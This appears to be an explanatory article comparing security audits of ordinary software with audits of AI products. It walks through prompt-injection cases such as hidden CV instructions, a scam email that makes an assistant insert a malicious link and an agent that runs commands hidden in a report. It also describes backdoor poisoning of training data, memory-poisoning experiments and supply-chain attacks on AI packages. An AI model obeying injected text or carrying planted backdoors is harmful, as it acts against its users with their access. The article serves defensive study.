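# Security Audits of AI Products for Injection and Poisoning, Compared with Audits of Ordinary Software

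## Security audits of ordinary software, and how an AI product is built

A security audit is a systematic examination of a product for ways an attacker could make it do harm. It ends with a list of findings, each rated for severity, and a retest after the developers have made their fixes. Companies have audited ordinary software this way for decades. Large technology firms now also audit products that run on language models, where they look for two more kinds of flaw, prompt injection and poisoning. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction. Poisoning is the corruption of training data, the model itself, stored documents or software components before the system uses them. An AI audit follows most of the same procedure as an ordinary software audit, and the differences usually come from how engineers build AI products.

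### The steps of a conventional audit

A company might want to audit its webmail, a web application with no AI in it. Staff log in to read, search and send messages. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook for US federal agencies, divides such an audit into planning, execution, and a final phase of analysis and reporting.

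Planning begins with scope. The company and the testers sign a document called the rules of engagement, which names the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. It also sets the testing hours, whom to call when something breaks, and what happens to the data the testers collect. For the webmail, the testers might be allowed to attack the web server and its database but not the payroll system on the same network.

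The team then writes a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and what they can already do. An outsider with a browser and an employee with a valid login are separate cases, because the employee starts behind defences that stop the outsider. The team also records what it assumes an attacker cannot do, such as break the encryption. Finally, it marks the trust boundaries, the points where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. In webmail, every incoming message crosses a trust boundary, as does any text typed into the search box.

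The auditors then read the source code. Human reviewers look for mistakes in logic, such as a page that displays a message without checking whose message it is. Static analysis automates part of this work. A program examines the source code without running it and traces, for example, whether text from the search box can reach the database unaltered. Testing that starts from the source code is called white-box testing, and Scarfone and colleagues consider it the more efficient way to find flaws in custom applications. However, it misses defects in the interfaces between components and defects introduced when someone compiles, installs or configures the program.

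Dynamic testing covers some of that gap because it works on the running application. Equinor's *Security Testing*, a page of developer guidance from the Norwegian energy company, describes tools that imitate a malicious user by probing and attacking a live web application. Fuzzing is a cruder method in which a program sends huge numbers of malformed inputs, such as attachments with damaged headers or addresses ten thousand characters long, and the tester looks for crashes. A crash often points to a buffer overflow, a flaw in which the program fails to check the length of an input and an attacker can use the excess to insert code. Scanners that look for known vulnerabilities are quicker to run, but they rely on a stored list of signatures, and someone has to review their output by hand. Scarfone and colleagues warn that these scanners raise many false alarms and also miss a good deal.

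In a penetration test, people actually attack the system with the tools that attackers use, mostly by chaining weaknesses together. Suppose a tester finds that the webmail pastes whatever a user types in the search box straight into a database command. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language that programs use to communicate with most databases. It makes the database execute part of the typed text as if the developer had written it. The tester uses the flaw to read the table of stored passwords, recovers a weak one, logs in as an administrator, and looks for further weaknesses from there. A scanner would have flagged a possible problem in the search box, but the penetration test shows what an attacker could do with it. The test can also crash the system, which is one reason to agree on the rules beforehand.

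The report lists each finding with its evidence, a severity rating and a recommended fix. A good report also gives the root cause. If nobody at the company reviews database code, the bug in the search box is only the first one found, and fixing it leaves the others in place.

Three public reference systems provide a common vocabulary for findings. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by type; SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. MITRE's *About CWE* describes it as a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogues flaws in particular products, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its characteristics, and in current versions a score of 9.0 or higher is critical.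 The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page cautions that the score expresses severity and "is not a measure of risk".

To fix the search box, a developer rewrites the line so that the database receives the command and the typed text separately. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the company try the change on a test system first, clear it with whoever manages changes, install it and then check it. They say testers can verify the fix only by running "a mirror copy of the original test". This is easy with webmail, because the tester can send the same text to the same search box and see whether the attack still works.

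### Audits, penetration tests, red teams and certificates

A penetration test is one technique used in a security audit, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. An audit also covers code, documents and settings that an outside attacker would never see.

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker, or as a user who meets its failures, instead of checking it against a list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation later used the approach in Cold War simulations, and it reached computing in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began to use red teams on classified systems. A security red team typically picks a goal, such as reading the finance director's mail, and uses any means to reach it, including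 a phone call to the help desk.

Scarfone and colleagues describe a covert style of testing in which only senior management knows that the exercise is happening. They say it shows how much damage an intruder could do and how the staff respond, but leaves many vulnerabilities undiscovered because the team normally goes in through the most basic one it can find. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the AI industry has narrowed red teaming to finding flaws in the model. They want red teams to examine the whole system around it, from the first design onwards. This seems right for a product that can send mail, since the same model does far less harm in a chat window with no tools.

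In compliance certification, an outside assessor checks an organisation against the requirements of a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and issues a certificate if it meets them. The company could earn a certificate with the faulty search box still in place if the standard requires a review process and the company has one. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that standards and testing should take an organisation "80, 90% of the way", and that it then has to use its judgement about whatever the checklist leaves out.

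### How engineers assemble an AI product

Suppose the company now adds a mail assistant to its webmail. It reads the employee's inbox, searches internal files and can send messages. That makes it an agent, an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text.

An AI product is built around a language model, which the company probably rents from a supplier. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, set during training. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the output is complete. The weights do not change as people use the product, so nothing carries over automatically from one request to the next, and whatever should influence the answer has to be in the sequence.

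An ordinary program, called the application, builds that sequence. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The application then adds descriptions of the tools, which in this case are for searching the inbox, searching files and sending a message. If the product has a memory, the application also adds notes saved from earlier sessions. The employee's request follows.

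Suppose the request is to find out when a supplier will deliver and tell the warehouse. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that names the inbox search and gives the supplier as the search term. The application recognises the format, runs the search, appends the emails it finds to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This time the output might name the file search, and the application appends some passages from the contract. On the next run, the output names the sending tool and gives the warehouse's address and a sentence saying the delivery is due on Thursday, and the application sends the email. The model only produces text for ordinary code to act on, and has no connection to the mail server.

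Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, studied OpenClaw, a real product with the same structure. It is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and its tools can execute commands and read, write or edit files. In their opening example, which could also have happened to the mail assistant, an attacker emails a developer a project report with instructions hidden in it, and the developer asks the agent for a summary. With some models, OpenClaw issued the hidden commands, which would have sent out settings that can include passwords and access keys. This attacker is the weakest kind in their threat model, with no access to the victim's machine, and only needs the agent to open the file.

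This is possible because the developer's instructions, the employee's request, a page of the contract and a stranger's email all reach the model as one row of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and every token in the row can affect what the model produces next. The model has no equivalent of the separate channels that the repaired search box used for the command and the typed text.

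### Where the assistant strains conventional testing

Much of the mail assistant is still ordinary software. Its login, the permission checks on its file search, and the code that interprets the model's output can each contain the kind of bug that an ordinary audit would catch. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations on Microsoft's AI red team, said on Microsoft Research's podcast that a lot of what her field discusses comes down to traditional security vulnerabilities.

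Audits of ordinary software have never proved that a product is secure, since an audit can miss flaws. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot of security at one point in time, and say that no single technique gives a complete picture. Testers work to a deadline and avoid methods that might damage the system, while attackers have neither restriction. Martin finds it paradoxical that security has so much data but so few good measurements of what works. Both kinds of audit are imperfect, but conventional testing relies on some assumptions that usually hold for webmail and are less reliable for the assistant.

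One of these is that the product behaves the same way twice. The software around a model commonly picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same email and the same request can lead to a sent message on one run and a harmless summary on the next. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the first test. If a hostile email succeeds on one run in twenty, one clean retest is weak evidence of a fix, because an unfixed product would pass 95 times in 100. Ordinary programs can have race conditions, which an attacker can exploit only in a brief window while a program holds extra privileges. These are also hard to reproduce, but engineers treat them as exceptions. A laboratory that controls the model can switch the randomness off, but then it tests only one of the many outputs that customers might get.

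Auditors also rely on explicit control flow, meaning that the source code specifies which action can follow which input. In the webmail, a reviewer can trace the path from the search box to the database. The equivalent code in the assistant is a loop that runs the model and then runs whichever tool the output names. Static analysis of that loop shows that any email could lead to any tool, which is useful to know, but it doesn't identify which emails would actually do so. Large conventional systems also have more paths than anyone can follow, but each path is at least written in the code.

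Ordinary audits assume that a flaw has a location, ideally a line of code that someone can correct, and of their assumptions this one holds least well for AI products. Shan and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with each of six models. Before they added any defences of their own, the share of attacks that failed ranged from 17% with the weakest model (about 8 scenarios) to 83% with the strongest (about 39). OpenClaw's code was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, and a developer cannot edit those one by one to remove a single bad behaviour, as they could correct a line of code.

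The code also matters. OpenClaw came with no built-in security constraints, so Shan and colleagues wrote a layer that checks each action before it runs and asks a human to approve the risky ones. With that layer, the results ranged from 19% to 92%, so the product still depended on the model.

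## Injection: when data is obeyed as an instruction

The webmail's faulty search box and the OpenClaw agent that issued a stranger's commands have the same kind of flaw, which security engineers call injection. Both take in text that the developer meant as data and act on part of it as if the developer had written it. The search box has a complete fix, but specialists disagree about whether a language model can ever have one. The answer determines whether an auditor can reasonably write "fix this" in a report.

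### How a parameterised query removes SQL injection

Suppose an employee called Anna searches her mail for messages from someone called Jones. The application joins the developer's text to what she typed and sends the database a single string:

`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = 'anna' AND sender = 'Jones'`

The quotation marks show where each name begins and ends. When Anna searches for O'Brien, the string ends in `sender = 'O'Brien'`. The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it reads the sender's name as O and the remaining letters as part of the command. Those letters aren't valid SQL, so Anna gets an error message. An attacker who sees that error learns that typed text can be read as part of the command. If the attacker then types valid SQL after the apostrophe, such as a condition that is true for every message in the table, the database can return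 everyone's mail.

In a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with placeholders:

`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = ? AND sender = ?`

The database first receives the command with a placeholder for the name and works out its grammar, which settles what the command will do. The typed text arrives separately, and the database only compares it with the stored names. It searches for O'Brien as seven characters of text and treats an attacker's fragment of SQL as a name that matches no sender. This defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help. However, developers have to use the technique everywhere, and a placeholder can only stand for a value, so a column name that the user picks for sorting needs its own check. Auditors therefore still look for queries built by joining strings.

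David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. He wrote the piece because he kept meeting web security professionals who assumed that prompt injection was the same problem.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

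Prompt injection got its name in 2022. An injection is direct when the user types the injected text. For example, the mail assistant's system prompt might forbid searches of the personnel folder, and an employee might type something that gets the assistant to search it anyway. An injection is indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as an email or a page of a contract.

David C's example of indirect injection is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, and the candidate needs no access to the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, describes a similar attack on a mail assistant. A hidden instruction in a scammer's email makes the assistant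 include a malicious link in the summary an employee asked for.

A direct injection comes from a logged-in user, who can reach only what their own account allows if the ordinary permission checks work. An indirect injection comes from a stranger who acts with the employee's access.

A jailbreak is a direct injection meant to get past the model's own safety rules, such as a rule against helping with a crime. It may pose no danger to the company's mail. Usage of the terms varies. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot, while Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as injection only if the text imitates a more trusted source. A finding is clearer if it states which rule the attacker bypassed and who set that rule.

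### The confused deputy

David C thinks the confused deputy, an older flaw, is a better model for prompt injection. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write there. The billing records were in the same directory.

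One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler did. It did, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* attribute the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the system. The request did not show which authority the compiler should use. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but a customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

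The mail assistant is in the compiler's position, because it has the employee's access and takes in text from people who have none.

### Does a model have to confuse the two?

David C argues that a language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data, because it only ever predicts the next token. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection was. He advises companies to treat such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy", expect that somebody will sometimes confuse it, and reduce both the likelihood and the damage. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the application may be a poor use for a language model.

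The opening premise, that a model predicts the next token, is true, but it describes only what the model outputs and leaves open what the model can represent along the way. A model could in principle learn that text from an email never determines what comes next in the way that a request does.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes models with part of the distinction between instructions and data built in. A standard model turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the same wherever the token appears. In the ASIDE models, the software rotates this list by a fixed angle whenever the token belongs to data, so the token's role is available from the model's first layer. An attacker cannot forge the role by typing a marker, because the software assigns it according to where the text came from.

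They compared these models with ordinary ones that had the same training and used text markers to separate instructions from data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The models were small, the exchanges were single-turn, and the training included no examples of attacks. So a next-token predictor can separate instructions from data better than current products do, but the models still followed some instructions in tokens that were identified to them as data.

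The second step, that models enforce no boundary, has good support. Ye and colleagues studied how models internally represent the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including user, tool output and the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where the result depended on the wording and the markers had almost no influence. The classifier gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's.

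That conversation was a case study on one open model, but the study also included 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about the source to 70% where it found the most. This correlation fits the idea that a hidden command works when it sounds like something a user would write. The markers in the mail assistant's token sequence are therefore a weak signal even when the application places them correctly.

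### Training models to rank instructions

The third step is a prediction, so research could overturn it. The main attempt to do so is the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 with three levels. Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested it in GPT-4o mini that July and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

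*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's newer version, which ranks the system's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool output last. The rule starts with every possible response and takes the roles in order of rank. At each role, it keeps only the responses that also satisfy that role's instructions. If none would be left, it ignores that role.

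To train a model to follow higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones, researchers wrote tasks with a high-ranking rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to break the rule, then tested and revised them. The model being trained earned a reward whenever it followed the rule. Some tasks included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because otherwise the model could earn its reward by refusing everything.

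On OpenAI's fixed set of injection attacks, the trained model's score rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. Then 127 people attacked the models for bounties, revising their attempts as they went. They broke the original model in 36.2% of their assignments and the trained one in 11.7%, or 7.1% when a second check screened its answers. They also had to try harder, with about 52 attempts per assignment on the trained model against 33 on the original. The training cost a little quality in ordinary chat. The assignments were simple rules like the PIN, so the percentages don't carry over to a mail assistant, but anyone who had seen only the perfect score would have thought the problem solved. (What such rates can prove is the subject of a later section.)

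The ranking also leaves a gap, because it only resolves conflicts, and an injected instruction may not conflict with anything. For example, Anna might ask for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the contract to an outside address. The model can follow both instructions, so on a literal reading of the rule it should. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output. That is surely the intention, but it requires the model to judge which instructions are malicious.

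The mail assistant can't ignore every instruction in an email either. Anna might tell it to do whatever her manager asks in his last message, and a complete separation of data from instructions would remove that feature. The parameterised query has no such drawback, partly because nobody wants the database to execute a search term.

The ranking also relies on the application to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text under a privileged label more influence, so if ordinary code mistakenly puts an attacker's text under that label, the training helps the attacker.

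### The comparison with buffer overflows

Earlier in 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team were more hopeful. They expect engineers to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as they have done with buffer overflows.

That containment came from many partial measures. Processors began to block code from running in memory set aside for data. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code that the program already contained, and operating systems then shuffled the memory layout to make those fragments harder to find. Many newer programming languages check lengths automatically. Overflows still turn up, but an attacker often needs several flaws at once to exploit one.

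*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists partial defences of this sort, including firmer system prompts, a technique called Spotlighting that marks untrusted text, and tools that detect attacks. David C recommends some of the same defences. He warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

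The two sides disagree less than their comparisons suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that "one must assume" a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and they would judge a defence by whether it makes an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. David C would probably accept both points.

The comparison is weaker on mechanism. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection because in both cases the machine processes code and data differently, and engineers can make it enforce the difference. Some ARM processors, for example, tag regions of memory by purpose. Language models have nothing as strict so far. Microsoft's expectation is plausible if it means that attacks will become rarer and harder to carry out, and the fall from 36.2% to 7.1% is consistent with gradual containment. But Microsoft gives no date or threshold, and a product that reads mail from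 anyone faces far more than 52 attempts.

### Separation around the model

A company can still put the boundary outside the model. An operating system can stop a program from reading another user's files without knowing whether the program is malicious. Likewise, the mail assistant's application can block a tool from running, whatever the model has produced. Zverev and colleagues treat such controls as a separate line of work that can be combined with theirs.

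David C writes at one point that the risk "can't be mitigated", which is stronger than his earlier "may never". The stronger claim is more defensible for the model than for the product around it. His own advice also suggests this distinction, since he puts most weight on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do.

One rule he cites came from an exchange on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Like Hardy's remedy, the rule gives a request no more authority than the person who made it has. Once the supplier's email was in the token sequence, the assistant would be able to do only what the supplier could do. It would no longer be able to search the company's files, and Anna would have to send the note to the warehouse herself. The Record reported that the rule's author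 acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A later section covers designs that try to limit agents less.

Limits on tools also don't protect the recruiter, because the system that scores CVs may have no tools at all and the harm is in the score. Nor do they stop a summary from giving Anna the wrong delivery date because of an instruction in the email. When the attacker wants to change the answer itself, the remaining protection is a person who reads the source, which is the work the product was supposed to save.

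### Attacks in the wild

Researchers have repeatedly shown that indirect injection works, but until 2026 there was little evidence of how often anyone used it. In a study published that April, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. It used software to find pages with typical injection phrases and its Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place, and then people reviewed the remaining pages. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

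The real injections were mainly pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and efforts to keep AI agents away. Google found a small number that aimed to steal data and several that would delete the user's files, all of them crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count, so the category could have grown from a very small base.

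In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had planted 80.6% of them on their own sites. Most of the rest were in material that other people had posted, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar text. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,400. Roughly 4,000 of those were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose bots, and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers.

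They also tested whether the planted text works, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance was highest, at up to 8% of trials, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Labels and layout evidently help somewhat, but they aren't a boundary between data and instructions.

Some companies use injection for commercial gain. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that firms were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request that includes an instruction to remember the firm as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The text arrives as if the user had typed it, so it would count as direct injection, although the user is the victim.

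The web studies provide little evidence about the attack that matters most for the mail assistant, because both were searches for known phrases on public pages, and an email written for one company never appears in a web archive. Researchers have shown that such an email can work against a major product. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025. To find out how often criminals send such emails, someone would have to examine the records of the firms that run the assistants. David C advises those firms to log the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls may show up first.

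## Poisoning: when stored data or the model itself is corrupted

A prompt injection acts while the attacker's text is in the model's context, which the application discards when the session ends. A poisoning attack corrupts something the product keeps or depends on, so it can cause harm weeks later and affect people who never opened the attacker's text.

An attacker could corrupt six things behind the mail assistant:

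| What the attacker corrupts | Who can do it | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages the model's developer collects, or a contractor who writes training examples | Until the developer replaces the model, though further training may weaken it | Users of every product built on the model |
| Model weights | Someone who can alter or swap the file | Until someone installs a clean copy | Everyone who uses that copy |
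| Document store | Anyone who can add or edit a file that the assistant searches | Until someone corrects or deletes the file | Employees whose questions bring up the file |
| Long-term memory | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | Until someone deletes the entry and any copies | Usually one user |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes the tool | Until the company removes the tool or restores the text | Everyone whose assistant loads the tool |
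| Software package | The package's developer, or a thief with the developer's publishing password | Until the company removes the package and replaces any stolen passwords | Everyone who installs that version |

### Training data and model weights

Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples that teach it to behave as an assistant. Since anyone can publish a web page, an attacker can try to slip poisoned text into the pretraining data. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

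Earlier studies measured how much data an attacker must poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models therefore seemed harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The team trained 72 models in total, because they also varied the amount of text and ran each set-up three times.

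Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (roughly, the unpredictability) of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

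The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For these models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the text would have had to supply about 600 times as much.

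The planted behaviour was nearly harmless, because gibberish gives an attacker no data or control and a user notices it immediately. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They planted a more dangerous behaviour only through fine-tuning, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which they raised from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data to do this, perhaps by working for a contractor, and Souly and colleagues say researchers know less about how feasible that is.

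None of these experiments attacked a commercial model. The poisoned models did not go through the safety training that normally follows pretraining, and that training might remove a backdoor. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting pages into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. But getting pages in may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

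A company can no longer assume that a large model's clean training data will dilute poisoned documents. No one yet knows whether a backdoor that leaks a customer's mail would also require only 250 poisoned documents.

An attacker can also change the weights directly, for example by publishing an altered copy of a free model under a familiar name. This attack doesn't depend on web crawlers collecting planted text, but it affects only people who use the altered copy. The company with the mail assistant rents its model and never handles the weights, so it depends on its supplier to guard against both kinds of corruption.

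### Stored documents and memories

The mail assistant's file search compares a request with passages from the company's files and adds the closest matches to the token sequence. An employee who can edit the shared folder, or a supplier who can upload to it, could add a page that gives a false bank account for payments. The attack works only if the page resembles a likely question closely enough for the search to return it and the model then uses it in the answer. The page doesn't need to contain instructions, so a defence that scans documents for commands would miss it. An ordinary database can also hold a false record, but an employee who looks it up sees the record itself, whereas the assistant may merge the false account number with correct details from other files.

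An attacker can corrupt an assistant's memory with less access, because the product writes new entries based on whatever it reads. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one document and cannot see the user's memory, the system prompt or any later conversation. The researchers inserted text into news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to make an assistant save a false fact about its user. Results varied widely between models. Across 700 pairs of documents and false facts, the success rate reached 99.8% with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false facts that concerned an agent's actions.

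The researchers then started new conversations without the document, so that the attack could work only through the memory. The full attack, from the document to the later behaviour, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations when a separate program managed the memories. With an agent that could act through tools, it succeeded in up to 66% of tasks close to the attacker's goal. The researchers designed the new conversations to bring out the false memory, so the rate in everyday use would probably be lower.

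*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under conditions closer to everyday use. The researchers built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, some as long as 60 sessions. They added the attacker's text to the result of a single tool call, and the agent then carried on with ordinary work. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. When the researchers had another model revise the text to suit a particular memory system, attack success rose by between about 2% and 31%.

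Yang and colleagues also traced how the poison lasts. It can persist, with the agent repeatedly retrieving the original entry. It can also propagate when the agent follows the entry and saves a record of what it did, because that record also contains the attacker's instruction. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave the agent poisoned.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% for six classes of memory attack on two agents. They worked better on agents that read and wrote memory more freely, and existing defences against prompt injection stopped only some of the attacks.

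Companies already try to plant memories in ordinary users' assistants, for example through the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported. Its researchers found the hidden instructions in 60 days of links from email traffic, and every case came from a real business. Some of the sites offered health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could cause harm. Free tools for adding such buttons are publicly available and advertised as a way to improve visibility in AI answers. Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot.

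### Tools and software packages

Tool descriptions are stored text too. A tool's publisher writes its description, and the application adds that description to the token sequence whether or not Anna needs the tool. A dishonest publisher could include an instruction about how the assistant should use its other tools, such as the one that sends mail. The company may have read the description before installing the tool, but an update can change it.

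A publisher can also put the harm in a tool's code rather than its description. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, has an official MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI assistants through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Someone unconnected to Postmark copied the server's code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. Postmark says the impostor built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, then began sending a hidden copy of every email to an outside server.

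The security firm Koi, which discovered the theft, traced it to one added line of code. The assistant passed each message to the tool and got back a confirmation, so nothing in its token sequence showed the extra recipient. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi made contact, but it remained on computers where it was already installed. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimates that this one stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on guesses about how many of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use and how much mail each organisation sent.

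In March 2026, attackers targeted LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use models from many suppliers. Its release system ran a security scanner called Trivy and always installed the newest version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that they believe attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing passwords. These long-lived passwords were stored in the environment that the scanner shared with the release steps.

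On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to other machines. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so an auditor who read only that code would have missed the malware.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of the firm's engineers noticed the attack. A code editor plugin depended on LiteLLM, so the package was installed automatically. The malware ran every time Python started, and because it launched Python itself, it kept starting more copies of itself until the machine crashed. This was a bug, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer.

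LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and PyPI puts LiteLLM's usual rate at about 1,700. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version. Users who had pinned the package to an exact earlier version did not receive the malware.

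Both cases are ordinary supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker reaches a victim through software the victim chose to install. GitLab's advisory database lists the LiteLLM case under CWE-506, the standard category for embedded malicious code, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) uses the same category. Neither attack required a model to mistake data for an instruction, and the same code would have stolen the same emails and passwords from a program with no AI in it. Koi argues that MCP servers differ from other packages because assistants use them hundreds of times without a person checking. That can increase the losses, but a person who sent mail through the same code wouldn't have seen the hidden copy either.

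The two attacks went unnoticed for different lengths of time. PyPI recommends that developers wait, for example three days, before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM but not postmark-mcp, because Snyk published its warning nine days after the malicious release.

### When an injected email leaves a false memory

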